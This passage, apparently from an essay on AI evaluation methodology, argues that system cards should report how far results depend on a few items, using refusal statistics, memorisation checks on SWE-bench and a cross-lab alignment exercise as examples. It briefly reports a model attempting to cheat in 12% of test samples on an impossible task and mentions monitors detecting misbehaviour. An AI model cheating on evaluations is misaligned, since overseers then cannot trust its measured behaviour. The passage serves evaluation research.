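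These figures allow a rough removal test. If that one category explains the whole gap, it made up at most about 7% of the test and accounted for between two thirds and five sixths of Mythos Preview's failures. Without it, the failure rate would have been between about 0.4% and 0.8%. The two models also had almost equal failure rates, 0.86% and 0.81%, on a harder set of requests that didn't include the category, which supports this explanation. Which model looks safer therefore depends on how much weight drug requests get. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. Neither statement shows whether a few prompts or the whole category caused the failures.

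OpenAI gives similar partial information. In its summary of AISI's tests, it reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples and that the behaviour was "particularly pronounced" in one impossible task, but it doesn't give the rate without that task. Elsewhere in the same system card, OpenAI warns that an apparent decline in how well monitors could detect one kind of misbehaviour rests on only two to five positive cases per data point, and says it plans to improve how it reports results with so few cases. Such warnings are useful because they tell readers the number of cases behind a result.

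Other warnings are not quantified. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, say that their average scores depend heavily on "a fairly arbitrary set of 250 seed prompts", so the absolute values are not meaningful. They think that clear differences between models generally reflect differences in behaviour. That may be right for large differences, but the drug-request example shows that a small one can come from a single topic. OpenAI also cautioned that its half of the exercise did not directly represent real-world misbehaviour.

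Capability results have been checked more thoroughly. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic worried that the model had memorised solutions to SWE-bench programming problems. A grader scored each solution from 0 to 1 for signs of memorisation, and Anthropic recalculated the pass rates at every possible cutoff, showing how many problems remained at each one. If any model's solution to a problem was suspicious, Anthropic excluded that problem for all the models. At its reference cutoff, this removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark and narrowed the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The result closely resembles a removal curve. The main difference is that Anthropic ordered the problems by evidence of memorisation instead of by their effect on the score, which makes the exclusions easier to justify.

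Repairing a faulty case can be better than dropping it. A revision to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card describes 11 problems affected by leaks. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the problems, and the model still answered eight correctly. Dropping all 11 would have discarded eight valid successes, while keeping the original results would have credited the model with three answers it didn't get right on the second attempt.

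Many evaluations lack even a margin of error. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* found that 21 of 28 sets of reported results gave only point estimates. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* applied its 37-item checklist to the AIR 2024 benchmark, which fully met seven items and had gaps in how it handled uncertainty. Reporting standards could also include concentration, but developers would have to report it separately for each test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, accepts general statements about a whole suite for some of its criteria. A developer can describe its grading method once for 20 tests, but a removal count for one test can't be applied to the other 19.
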